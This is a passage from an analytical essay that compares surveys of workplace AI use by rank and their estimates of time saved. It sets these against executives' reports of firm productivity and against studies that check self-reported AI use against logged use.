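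Section's totals have a different problem, which is that leaders make up a larger share of its sample than of most large companies. In the survey, 40% of non-managers, 2% of executives and 24% of all respondents said they save no time. Non-managers therefore can't make up more than about 60% of the sample, even if every middle manager answered like an executive. In a typical company, the share saving nothing would be higher than 24%, and the share saving more than eight hours would be lower than 14%.

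Section's June 2026 edition, based on a survey of 5,026 American knowledge workers, found that weekly AI use had risen to 67%, from 55% the previous autumn. Its key findings don't include hours saved by rank, so the 2025 figures remain the latest. In the same survey, 57% of executives and 18% of individual contributors said AI was widely integrated into workflows. That question is about the company, and executives who have approved an expensive software contract may answer it differently from employees who don't yet have access.

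### How much of the gap comes from use

In BCG's survey, leaders report more time savings than staff both because more of them use AI and because those who use it report saving more. Among regular users in the 2026 edition, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees said they save at least eight hours a week.

Multiplying these shares by the rates of regular use implies that 56% of all leaders (0.60 × 0.93) and 31% of all frontline employees (0.42 × 0.74) save a full working day. This assumes that nobody who uses AI less than several times a week saves a whole day with it, which seems safe.

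The gap between leaders and frontline employees is therefore 18 points among regular users and 25 points among everyone. About 10 of the 25 points come from the difference in regular use (19 points, multiplied by the 51% average share of users who save a day). About 15 come from the difference in savings among users (18 points, multiplied by the 83.5% average rate of use). So if frontline employees used AI as regularly as leaders did, roughly two-fifths of the gap would close. Using averages is a convention, and other methods attribute between 8 and 11 points to use and the rest to savings.

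The two sets of percentages come from slightly different groups. BCG had 9,923 regular users but excluded 934 of them as "outliers" when it reported time saved. The slides don't define an outlier, but these were most likely people who claimed implausibly large savings. The overall share of regular users saving a day or more, reported as 52%, would be 57% if all 934 had said they saved that much and 47% if none had. The effect on the gap depends on how many of them were leaders.

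BCG's 52% has the same flaw as Section's totals. In a firm where only 5% of staff are leaders and 15% are managers, BCG's rates imply that about 45% of regular users, and about 35% of all staff, would save a day or more.

Reported time savings vary by department as well as by rank. In BCG's survey, 60% of frontline marketing employees who use AI regularly say they save at least a day a week, the same share as among leaders. In IT, the share is 53%.

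In BCG's survey, 77% of leaders who use AI regularly say that it has made their work more enjoyable, against 57% of frontline employees. Leaders' answers are not more positive on every question, though, as more of them also say that AI has increased their mental strain (48% against 37%). Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that most frequent users in Gallup's surveys had noticed no difference in how mentally demanding their work was, although they were spending fewer hours on searches and drafting.

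The same calculation is possible for a survey of public-sector workers, though with a much lower bar for what counts as a gain. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 people in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. The results were published in November 2026 but collected in March 2025, so they are older than Section's. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not weight the answers. About 40% of respondents supervised other people, a much broader category than BCG's leaders. Among those who had used generative AI, 85% of supervisors and 75% of others said it had increased their productivity.

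| Survey and group | Use AI | Users who report the gain | Everyone who reports the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG: leaders | 93% | 60% | 56% |
| BCG: frontline employees | 74% | 42% | 31% |
| Esnaashari and colleagues: supervisors | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Esnaashari and colleagues: others | 62% | 75% | 46% |

In the public sector, the gap between supervisors and other employees is 10 points among generative AI users and 19 points among everyone. About 12 of the 19 points arise because supervisors are more likely to use generative AI, and the other 7 because those who use it are more likely to report a gain. In BCG's survey, differences in savings among users account for more of the gap than differences in use. This is probably mainly because the surveys set different thresholds for a gain. Nearly anyone who keeps using a chatbot will agree that it has helped, so a gap measured that way largely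 reflects who uses it at all. Far fewer people can say that it saves them eight hours a week, and whether they can depends more on how much they use it and for what.

Differences between countries don't seem to explain the public-sector gap between supervisors and others. South Africans used generative AI most (84%) and were generally the most positive about it, and half of them were supervisors. But British respondents used it least (55%), and nearly half of them were supervisors too. If supervisors and others had both used it at their region's average rate, the gap would have been only about one point, instead of the 15 that the survey found.

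Gallup's comparison is less precise about the size of the gain, but its sample is much better. In 2026, 21% of leaders and 13% of individual contributors said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, a gap that Gallup says has widened over time. At organisations that had implemented AI, 65% of employees called the effect positive to some degree, so most people at every rank who see a benefit apparently consider it modest. Among users, 45% of those who used AI for one or two purposes reported a positive effect, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more, a much wider gap than the one between ranks.

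### Larger firms, larger gaps

Asana's Australian survey didn't measure time saved, but it found a wider gap between executives and workers at larger organisations. The gap was in scores for "AI execution", which reflect respondents' answers about conditions for putting AI to work at their organisation. Lagonsin reports that it was 17 points overall, about 23 at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and about 12 at smaller ones. The survey questioned 300 senior decision-makers and 700 knowledge workers, recruited separately through an online panel, so the two groups weren't judging the same companies.

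Respondents at larger organisations gave lower scores overall, 61.7 against 64.9 at smaller ones. If executives made up 30% of respondents in both size groups, as they did in the whole sample, executives at larger firms would have been somewhat more positive than those at smaller firms (about 78 against about 73), and workers somewhat more negative (about 55 against about 61).

This could be because the head of a 40-person company can see employees' work directly, while the head of a bank learns about it through presentations. Another possible reason is that large firms buy more software before working out how to use it. Half of respondents at larger organisations said AI was in use across the organisation or fully embedded, compared with 42% at smaller ones, even though the larger organisations scored worse on execution.

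If the same pattern holds for time saved, the best-known surveys overstate the gap for the economy as a whole, because Section and BCG both surveyed only large organisations. But a single survey of ratings in one country is weak evidence for this.

### Hours saved across the whole workforce

The Real-Time Population Survey yields much smaller estimates of time saved than any of the consultancies' surveys. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives a quarterly estimate of the share of all US work hours that generative AI saves. It was 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate counts people who did not use generative AI for their job in the previous week as saving no time.

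The FRED Blog reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI that week. Dividing the average time saved across all workers by that share gives a saving for users alone of about 5.5% of hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, assuming that users work about as long as everyone else. In November 2024 the figure for users was 5.4%. The average user in 2026 saves about as much time as the average user did 18 months earlier, despite much better software, and nearly all of the growth in hours saved has come from more people using generative AI. Experienced users may still have improved, since newcomers who save little would pull the average down.

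The US Census Bureau, which asked nearly the same question in March 2026, got a very similar answer. In U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70% of these had used it in the previous week. That makes 38.5% of all workers, almost exactly the economists' figure, although the Bureau's definition of AI is broader and includes voice recognition. Those who had used it that week said how many additional hours they would have needed to finish their work without it:

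| Additional hours needed without AI | Share of the previous week's users |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Less than 1 | 25% |
| 1 to 2 | 31% |
| 3 to 4 | 15% |
| More than 4 | 15% |
| AI took additional time | 3% |

If each bracket is counted at its midpoint and the top one as six hours, the average saving is about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Two surveys by different teams therefore found nearly the same rate of use and nearly the same saving per user. But people in both surveys answered the same question by guessing, so if people generally guess too high or too low, both results will be wrong by about the same amount.

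Surveys that report the share of people saving at least a working day a week can be put on one footing by including everyone they surveyed, whether or not they use AI:

| Survey | Whom it covers | Saving | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | US workers | More than 4 hours | 6% |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | US workers | 8 hours or more | 9% |
| Section, autumn 2025 | Office workers at firms with 1,000 or more employees | More than 8 hours | 14% |
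| BCG, 2026 | White-collar staff without managerial duties, at organisations with revenue of $100 million or more | 8 hours or more | 31% |
| BCG, 2026 | Leaders at the same kind of organisation | 8 hours or more | 56% |

Even the two surveys of all US workers disagree. The Census Bureau's answers imply that about 6% save more than four hours, while 9% of the workers surveyed by Lazer and colleagues say they save eight or more. They account for more than half of the hours saved in that survey. Lazer and colleagues used an opt-in sample, which may explain part of the difference.

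Restricting the comparison to office jobs would raise the 9% share of workers who save eight hours. Lazer and colleagues found that 33% of all workers save at least an hour a week, compared with 54% in banking and finance and 74% in information and technology. If the share saving eight hours rose in the same proportion, it would be about 15% in banking and finance, close to Section's 14%, and about 20% in information and technology, still below BCG's 31%.

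### Why BCG's savings are so much larger

If 31% of frontline employees save at least eight hours a week, the average for all frontline employees is at least 2.5 hours, even if the others save nothing. That is 6% of a 40-hour week, nearly three times the 2.2% that the economists find for all workers. For leaders, the minimum average is 4.5 hours, or 11%.

Part of the difference comes from who is counted. BCG's headline figures cover only white-collar workers at large organisations who use AI at least several times a week. The economists include cooks and bus drivers, and count anyone who opened a chatbot even once in the previous week as a user. But frequency of use can't explain the gap by itself. In the Census Bureau data, about 34% of the previous week's users had used AI every day, and 15% had saved more than four hours. Even if everyone who saved that much was a daily user, they would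 make up only 44% of daily users. BCG's regular users are a wider group than daily users, yet 52% of them report saving twice as much.

The economists' answer brackets also stop at "more than 4" hours, so a person who saves 12 hours gives the same answer as one who saves five. This could hide some very large savings, but the effect on the average is limited because few people are in that bracket. If the 15% at the top of the Census Bureau's scale save ten hours each instead of six, the average saving per user rises from about two hours to about 2.6.

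The wording of the question probably matters more. The economists' question compares two whole weeks, one with AI and one without, so the saving already accounts for time spent writing prompts or correcting mistakes. BCG's slides don't include the wording of its question. If it asked how much time AI saves in a week, people may well have added up the times it helped without subtracting the time they lost when it didn't. In the same survey, 52% of respondents said that they now spend more time reviewing and correcting AI output.

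Very large savings also require heavy use. According to The FRED Blog, generative AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.2%, so an hour of assisted work saved about 20 minutes. At that rate, a person would need about 23 hours of assisted work a week to save eight hours, and the average user does six to seven. Some people use AI that much, and programmers who hand whole tasks to it can save far more than 20 minutes an hour, but it is hard to believe that 42% of regular users among ordinary white-collar staff do either.

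Like BCG, *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), published by the workplace software company Glean, reports large savings. Workers say AI saves them 11 hours a week, five times the saving that the economists find among users. The report is largely about the human labour of managing AI and its mistakes, which may well take up some of the 11 hours.

The closest comparison between ranks in the economists' data is a breakdown by occupation. Bick and colleagues estimate that people in management occupations saved 3.7% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for all workers. In a 40-hour week, that is about an hour and a half compared with 52 minutes. The managers' figure was 2.5% in late 2024 and has grown at about the same pace as everyone else's.

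Much of that difference seems to come from the kind of work that managers do. Bick and colleagues estimate that in the first quarter of 2026, workers in business and financial occupations, which include accountants and analysts, saved about 3.2% of their hours, and managers saved 3.5%. The difference of 0.3 points is about seven minutes a week, which is too small to take seriously in a survey of 5,000 to 6,000 people, only some of whom work in either group. But management occupations range from chief executives to restaurant managers, and there are far more restaurant managers than chief executives. Managers in general may save little more than accountants while the few at the top save a great deal more, and the occupational averages would hardly show it.

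## What executives report about their own firms

The central banks' business panels survey top executives. When economists ask them about their firm's output rather than their own working week, their answers are very different from those of the executives who told Section that AI saves them a day or more.

### Sales per employee in four countries

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked panels in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. Executives rated AI's effect on their firm's sales per employee over the past three years on a five-point scale, from a large fall (more than 5%) to a large rise. The share who chose "no effect" was 91% in the United States and Germany, 89% in Britain and 79% in Australia.

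The researchers averaged the answers by counting a large effect as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and no effect as zero. The result is a gain of 0.29% over three years, which would be £290 per employee in the insurance office with sales of £100,000 per employee.

An average so close to zero depends heavily on how executives used the "no effect" answer. Sales per employee can easily move by several per cent a year as prices, orders and staffing change, so a finance director would probably not notice an AI effect of under 1%. If each of the 89% who reported no effect had really gained half a per cent, the average would be about 0.7%, more than twice the published figure but still small.

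Executives report slightly larger productivity gains in industries with more desk work. In Britain, they put the gain at 0.8% in information and communications, 0.5% in professional and scientific firms, and zero in construction.

The executives also reported how much they used AI themselves in a typical working week. Across the four countries, 28% never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. The researchers counted these bands as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours, which gives an average of about 1.5 hours. The 28% figure is from the March 2026 revision of the paper. Fortune reported that a quarter of the executives never used AI, which was the figure in the first version.

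Use is rising quickly from this low level. In Britain, the share of executives who never used AI fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% around the turn of the year, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Use also varies by job. Among the British respondents, 15% of chief executives and 3% of finance chiefs used AI for more than five hours a week. Using the researchers' values for each band of hours, the average is about 2.1 hours for chief executives and 1.2 for finance chiefs, who make up nearly two-thirds of the British panel.

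Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 US workers in December 2025. These workers used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, while American executives used AI of any kind for 1.7 hours. In Britain, employees averaged about two hours and executives 1.4. Executives chose from ranges of hours, while employees reported the time they spent on the days they used it, so the employees' small lead may mean little. Surveys of AI use by rank normally find leaders well ahead, but there is no sign of that here.

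### What each side expects next

The employee survey repeated the executives' questions about sales per employee and staff numbers. Employees answered about their own employers, which were not necessarily firms in the executive panel.

| Effect of AI on the firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Number of employees, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
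| Sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Number of employees, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |

Employees report a larger productivity gain so far than executives do, whereas most surveys of time saved find the reverse. Both gains are below half a per cent. Executives expect more than twice the future productivity gain that employees do, and they expect AI to cut jobs, while employees expect it to add them.

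Executives expect AI to raise their firm's output by 1.1%, and employees expect a similarly modest 1.4%. Each figure adds the percentage changes the group expects in sales per employee and in the number of employees, which together approximate output growth. Much of the disagreement about productivity is therefore about jobs, since executives expect AI to slightly reduce the number of employees and employees expect it to slightly increase it.

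Executives and employees therefore report nearly the same effects from AI over the past three years but differ in their forecasts. The 2.25% gain that executives predict is for the next three years, so employees cannot have overlooked it.

Executives have some advantages in making the forecast. They decide how many people to hire, so their predictions about staff numbers are partly plans. A subsample of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment said that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, not from more people leaving. Employees would find that hard to foresee, because no colleague has to leave. But the panels' good record is for forecasts of total sales and employment one year ahead. Predicting AI's effect over three years is much harder, and executives have no track record of doing it.

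Executives' forecasts also vary widely. Across all four countries, 60% expect AI to have no effect on sales per employee in the next three years, 25% expect a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expect a gain of more than 5%. The average forecast is a gain of 1.4%, and the 12% who expect the largest gains account for about 0.9 points of it.

### Two answers from the same finance chiefs

The same executive can report a much larger or smaller gain depending on the question. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. Of these, 602 belonged to the CFO Survey, a quarterly panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The other 132 came through a professional association, Nasdaq and Duke's alumni. The study's *Internet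 Appendix* (2026) reports a response rate of 24% for the whole CFO panel, or 45% for those who had answered any survey in the previous two years. The median firm had 118 employees.

The researchers asked how much AI had changed each of 11 things at the firm, including output per worker, revenue and total employment. The answers were again bands, such as a rise of 1% to 5%, which the researchers counted as 3%. This gave them two measures of productivity. The reported gain is simply the answer about output per worker. The implied gain comes from the other two answers:

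implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If a finance chief reports that AI raised revenue by 1% to 5% and did not change employment, the implied productivity gain, using the midpoint of the range, is 3 − 0, or 3%. If the chief reports that AI also cut employment by 1% to 5%, the implied gain is 3 − (−3), or 6%.

| Average gain due to AI | Reported | Implied |
|---|---|---|
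| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The productivity gain executives reported for 2025 is three times the gain implied by their other answers about their own firms in the same questionnaire. Fortune (2026) wrote that the researchers had calculated the smaller figure from actual revenue and employment data. In the May 2026 version of the paper, however, that figure comes from the executives' own estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment, so the comparison is between two sets of impressions rather than between impressions and company accounts.

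Both averages reflect gains at a minority of firms. At least half of the finance chiefs reported no gain in output per worker for 2025, and at least three-quarters had an implied gain of zero or less.

Baslandze and colleagues think delay explains most of the difference. Workers may finish tasks sooner while the firm is still experimenting and learning, and the extra revenue comes later. Customers may also get a better service without yet paying more for it. Economists call this pattern a productivity paradox, after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *AI, productivity, and work*, the researchers' summary, adds that firms often have to reorganise and make other investments before a new technology pays off.

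In support, they point out that the reported gain for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in all four broad sectors they examined, as it would if revenue lagged by a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same finance chiefs, so the match shows only that the finance chiefs expect the revenue to arrive.

The gap might also persist for reasons other than delay. Writing letters faster raises output per worker at the insurance office, but revenue per worker won't rise to match unless the office takes on more business or employs fewer people. And if AI makes work cheaper for every firm in an industry, competition may push prices down enough that revenue per worker stays the same even though each worker produces more.

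Consistent with this account, implied gains in 2025 were about 0.8 points higher at firms whose finance chiefs rated developing products as a very important reason to invest in AI, and the same was true of reaching or serving customers. Giving that rating to production efficiency or lower labour costs made no difference that year. These results are less informative than they look because finance chiefs said AI had hardly changed employment in 2025. The implied gain is therefore nearly the same as their answer about revenue, and firms that buy AI to increase sales would naturally credit it with more sales.

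Even the implied gain of 0.6% in one year is larger than the 0.24% over three years that American executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues. Sampling could explain some of the difference, since people with something to say about AI may have been more likely to answer a survey devoted to it. The wording may also matter, because a list of 11 things that AI might have changed could prompt people to look for changes more than one question about sales per employee would. Neither study can show which figure is closer to the truth. Both are far below the gains that executives report for their own working week.

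### Revenue and costs

The consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories from 30 September to 10 November 2025, almost exactly when Section was surveying office workers. According to PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), 30% of the executives said AI had increased their company's revenue in the previous 12 months, and 26% said it had lowered costs. 12% reported both, and 56% reported neither.

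The 56% includes two groups. About 42% of all the chief executives saw no change in either revenue or costs. Another 12% said that AI had raised their costs without changing their revenue, roughly the same share as reported both benefits.

In PwC's survey, 44% of chief executives reported some benefit, while only about a tenth of executives on the central banks' panels saw any effect on sales per employee. These figures are not directly comparable. PwC gave people two ways to report a benefit and set no minimum size, so a company that cancelled one translation contract could report lower costs even if its sales per employee were unchanged. PwC's companies also tend to be larger, with more than 60% taking in over $100 million a year, whereas the median firm in the finance chiefs' survey had revenue of $46 million. PwC weights its global figures by the size of each country's economy, so American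 answers count heavily.

The 56% is also not a failure rate for companies that have seriously tried AI, because no more than 22% of chief executives said they applied it to a large extent in any of the five areas PwC asked about, such as support services or generating demand. PwC found that 44% of companies with both benefits applied AI widely to their own products and services, compared with 17% of the others. It attributes their success to what it calls strong AI foundations, but as a consulting firm it can sell advice on building them. Companies that were already well run may also be better at both adopting AI and benefiting from it.

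### The picture by the end of 2026

The four national panels were due to repeat their AI questions twice a year from 2026, and Britain already has a newer figure. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, quotes the Bank of England's November report on monetary policy, in which firms on the Bank's panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years. The Bank takes this to mean a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. Heaton calculates that a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago would now handle about one more a month.

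The new figure of "around 0.5%" allows an early check on the executives' forecast. Around the turn of the year, the British panel reported a gain of 0.29% so far and expected a further 1.9% over the next three years. At an even pace, the gain would have grown by about half a percentage point in the first ten months, but it seems to have grown by only about 0.2 points. Progress so far looks slower than the executives predicted, though they may have expected most of the improvement in the second and third years, and the new figure is too round for a precise comparison.

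American finance chiefs' forecast of 1.8% for 2026 has not yet been checked in this way. The CFO Survey's June and September commentaries, published by the Richmond Fed (2026), instead covered oil prices and firms' access to finance.

National statistics are consistent with small gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on American productivity growth appeared small so far. They think the recent pickup probably comes from things that began before generative AI spread. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, and AI has improved considerably since then.

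Executives sound more enthusiastic when they talk to investors. A Financial Times analysis of earnings calls, cited by Fortune, found that 374 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI between September 2024 and 2025, and most described its effects as entirely positive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly refer to AI when they discuss productivity on these calls, although AI's effect on productivity is not clear in national data.

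Those companies are much larger than most of the firms on the central banks' panels, so they may really have gained more. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that the heaviest adopters did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. Outside the technology industry, the companies with the least productive staff might be the most eager to adopt AI, which would hide a real gain. It seems at least as likely that executives describe AI differently to shareholders, who may reward optimism, than to a central bank that publishes only averages.

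### How both kinds of executive can exist

Only 2% of executives surveyed by Section said they never used AI, compared with 28% of those on the central banks' panels. More than 40% of Section's executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while only 7% of the panels' executives used it for five or more hours a week. The surveys took place within a few weeks of each other, so timing explains almost none of the difference. Both sets of results could accurately reflect what respondents said.

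Differences in survey wording explain some of the discrepancy. Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes every working day is a daily user in a survey about frequency, but falls in the "up to 1 hour" band in a survey about weekly hours. Time saved can also be much greater than time spent using AI. A chief executive who spends five minutes getting a summary of a report that would have taken an hour to read saves 55 minutes. At that rate, an executive could save eight hours a week with less than one hour of AI use, although few tasks are likely to go so well.

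The results also depend on which firms and people are surveyed. Section surveyed office workers at firms with at least 1,000 employees, while the British panel draws on firms with ten or more, half of them with fewer than about 100. These include builders, hotels and farms, whose directors may have little use for a chatbot. The panels also rely heavily on finance chiefs, who use AI less than chief executives do.

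Firm size explains less of the gap than it seems to. In the British data, Yotzov and colleagues found that executives at larger firms used AI slightly less, about 0.2 hours a week less for each tenfold increase in staff. The difference vanished after they adjusted for industry, the age of the directors and other characteristics. Restricting the comparison to chief executives does not close the gap either, since only 15% of those in Britain used AI for more than five hours a week.

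That leaves recruitment as a likely source of much of the difference. The American and British panels verify their members and don't pay them. It is less clear how Section found its executives, and a survey about AI skills may attract people who are proud of theirs. Section's figures may describe enthusiastic executives at large firms fairly well, but the central banks' panels represent executives in general better.

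### What the saved hours would mean for a firm

If all the time people say they save turned into output, their firms would see a noticeable gain. For example, a firm might have 50 executives, 150 managers and 800 other staff, each working 40 hours a week. In Section's survey, executives report saving about eight hours a week each and non-managers about two. Section has not published a figure for managers, so this example assumes four. The total is 400 + 600 + 1,600 = 2,600 hours a week, or 6.5% of the firm's 40,000. If *s* is the share of hours saved, output per hour rises by *s*/(1 − *s*), which here is 0.065/0.935, or about 7%.

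A 7% gain falls in the top band of the central banks' question, "more than 5%". At most 11% of executives could have chosen that answer, because 89% chose "no effect". Even if only the 50 executives saved time, their 400 hours would raise output per hour by 1%, more than three times the average gain reported by executives in the panels.

The more modest estimates of time saved are easier to reconcile with the panels. American employees spend 1.8 hours a week on generative AI. The economists' Real-Time Population Survey implies a saving of 21 minutes per hour of use, which would save these employees about 38 minutes a week, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. If none of that time is wasted, output per hour would rise by 1.6%, still more than six times the 0.24% that American executives report. But a finance chief could easily overlook a 1.6% gain spread over three years among the other things that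 affect sales per employee, and would be unlikely to miss a 7% gain.

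## Logged use compared with what people say

Almost every figure on AI use so far comes from people describing their own habits or their firm's. A few researchers have compared what people say with software logs, which record details such as how many prompts a person sent last week. As a group, people report how much they use AI fairly accurately, but they are less accurate about what they use it for, and individual answers can be far off.

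### How an answer about use goes wrong

Workers asked how often they use AI may forget the shortest uses, such as asking a chatbot whether a sentence reads well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, and let them use a chatbot if they wished. Participants used it for 47% of the tasks, while a separate group, asked only how they would prefer to do such tasks, chose AI for 33%. On the easier half of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. The second group was predicting its use rather than recalling it, and the tasks weren't part of anyone's job. But people who don't expect to use AI for trivial tasks probably don't remember doing so very well either, which would make their reports too low.

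Survey respondents may also answer from habit, because the question "How often do you use it?" makes people think of a normal week. Someone who uses a chatbot three or four days a week may call that daily, and someone who last opened one in the spring may say never. Asking about the previous week, as the Real-Time Population Survey does, should reduce the problem. But Gallup asks about general habits and found the same rate of daily use, so this kind of rounding probably doesn't distort the national total much.

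Workers may not notice AI that is built into other software. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares what European workers told interviewers in 2024 with what firms reported to an official survey that year. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much as German and Austrian workers. Where firms report a lot of AI and workers report very little, the paper suggests that the AI is probably running in the background. Part of the difference may also come from what was measured, because the workers' figure covers only generative AI and the firms' figure covers all AI.

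What employees say about their AI use may also depend on who they think will see their answers. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed staff at Microsoft, which strongly encourages them to use AI. One product manager (someone who decides what a software team should build) complained of colleagues "flooding channels with the slightest possible AI experience to appear relevant". Employees in such a workplace have a reason to exaggerate their use, while those whose colleagues regard AI as cheating have a reason to keep quiet about it.

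| Source of error | Effect on reported use |
|---|---|
| Forgetting brief uses | Too low |
| Answering from habit | Too high for people who use AI most days, too low for people who rarely do |
| Not noticing AI inside other software | Too low |
| Wanting to look up to date | Too high |
| Hiding use from an employer or colleagues | Too low |

None of these errors creates a gap between leaders and staff unless it affects one group more than the other:

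reported gap = true gap + (leaders' average error − staff's average error)

If leaders use AI for five hours a week, staff use it for three, and everyone overreports by an hour, the reported gap is still the correct two hours. If only the leaders overreport by an hour, the reported gap is three hours.

Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but not in the share of people above a high threshold. Suppose 100 people all use AI for exactly six hours a week, and their guesses are spread evenly from four hours too low to four hours too high. The average guess is right, but about 25 people will report eight hours or more. Surveys can overstate the share of people who save a full working day in the same way.

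### Studies that compare answers with logs

The largest body of evidence is older and concerns other media. In 2021, Parry and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) of 106 comparisons between self-reported and logged use of digital media, such as smartphones. The average correlation was 0.38, where 0 means the answers have no relation to the logs and 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly. Squared, this means the answers account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. People may remember their chatbot use better than their phone use, because they pick up a phone many times a day without thinking but have to type or say something to use a chatbot.

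The closest workplace equivalent found almost the same correlation. In spring 2025, Ulloa and colleagues asked Microsoft's product managers how often they used generative AI for work. Of the 885 who replied, 731 agreed to share records of their use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's chatbot for office software. The researchers ranked people by their answers and by how many queries they had sent, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.37.

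That is a modest result, but the answers may be better than it suggests. The question covered all generative AI tools and the logs covered one, so anyone who preferred a different chatbot would seem to have exaggerated. The answers were also coarse. About three-quarters of those who answered appear to have said "daily or almost daily", which puts a person who sends five queries a day level with one who sends fifty. (The published shares add up to only 82%, probably because managers, who received different questions, are still in the base.) If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of people choosing each answer, and few people have identical query counts, then even perfectly accurate answers can't reach a correlation higher than

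√(1 − (*p*₁³ + *p*₂³ + …)).

Here that is about 0.75, so the 0.37 is roughly half of the maximum.

A group's average answer can be more accurate than its members' individual answers, because their errors partly cancel out. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares 24 people's survey answers with 24 chat histories donated by volunteers. Voncken recruited participants through Instagram and the intranet of a software and media company. The thesis doesn't link answers to histories, so it can't show whether a particular person misreported. Sessions per day and session length were about the same in the survey answers and the histories, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained.

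The answers and the histories differed much more on the kinds of use. The share of people whose typical prompt was one short sentence was 42 percentage points higher in the histories than in the answers, and the share who typically wrote a short paragraph was 54 points lower. People may remember the careful prompt that opened a conversation and forget short follow-ups such as "make it shorter". The median person reported two broad kinds of task, such as writing or coding, while the median history contained four. In groups of 24, one person accounts for about four percentage points, so only differences as large as these deserve attention.

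*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a similar pattern among 211 undergraduates who learned about a technical topic and wrote an essay, with access to AI assigned at random. Access raised use by 65.9 percentage points according to logs of the ChatGPT accounts the researchers provided, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own answers about a week later. The logs didn't cover other chatbots, so the true difference may be slightly larger, but the students' answers about whether they had used AI were nearly right.

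The students were less forthcoming about how they had used the chatbot. The logs showed 56% asking for explanations, while 46% said they had. For drafting text, the figures were 29% and 17%, and for editing, 23% and 14%. The self-reported share was therefore about four-fifths of the logged share for explanations, but only about three-fifths for drafting and editing. Forgetting would presumably affect all three about equally. Students may have been more reluctant to report having the chatbot write for them because that looks more like cheating than asking for explanations does, even in an experiment that allows it. This evidence of social pressure is indirect, and the language model that classified the logs may also have counted some requests as drafting that the students would not.

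*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors when people described their personal use. The researchers collected about 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. They sorted requests about subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job, into eight roles that the AI could play. In four of them, it supplied a judgment or decision, and in the other four it helped people reach their own. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role they used most. Guessing at random would have produced six or seven correct answers.

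People were more likely to underreport roles in which AI supplied the judgment. When such a role was among someone's three most common uses, the person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Some of this may reflect confusion about what the roles meant, although 92% of participants, after seeing the analysis of their own histories, agreed that it was accurate.

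In a study published in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, found something similar among professionals. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 of them about their work, and about 65% described AI mainly as helping them do a task, while 35% described it as doing the task for them. In the company's records of Claude conversations, the shares were 47% and 49%. The interviews and the records came from different people. The records also don't show what people do after a conversation ends, so someone who copied a draft out of the chat and spent an hour rewriting it would appear to have handed over the whole job.

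Only the Microsoft study compares workers' answers with records of the same people's use on the job. Anthropic's study covers work but doesn't match individuals' answers with their records, and Voncken's combines use for work, education and private purposes. The students and the people who donated their personal conversations were not studied as employees. Together, the studies give some reason to trust surveys that ask whether people use AI, and less reason to trust surveys that ask how they use it.

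### What an employer's logs miss

An employer's logs don't depend on employees' memory, but they cover only software the employer monitors. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The company's internal system meters every request to a coding agent (software that writes and changes code on instruction). Of 584 engineers, 178 had no metered use over about six weeks in the summer of 2026.

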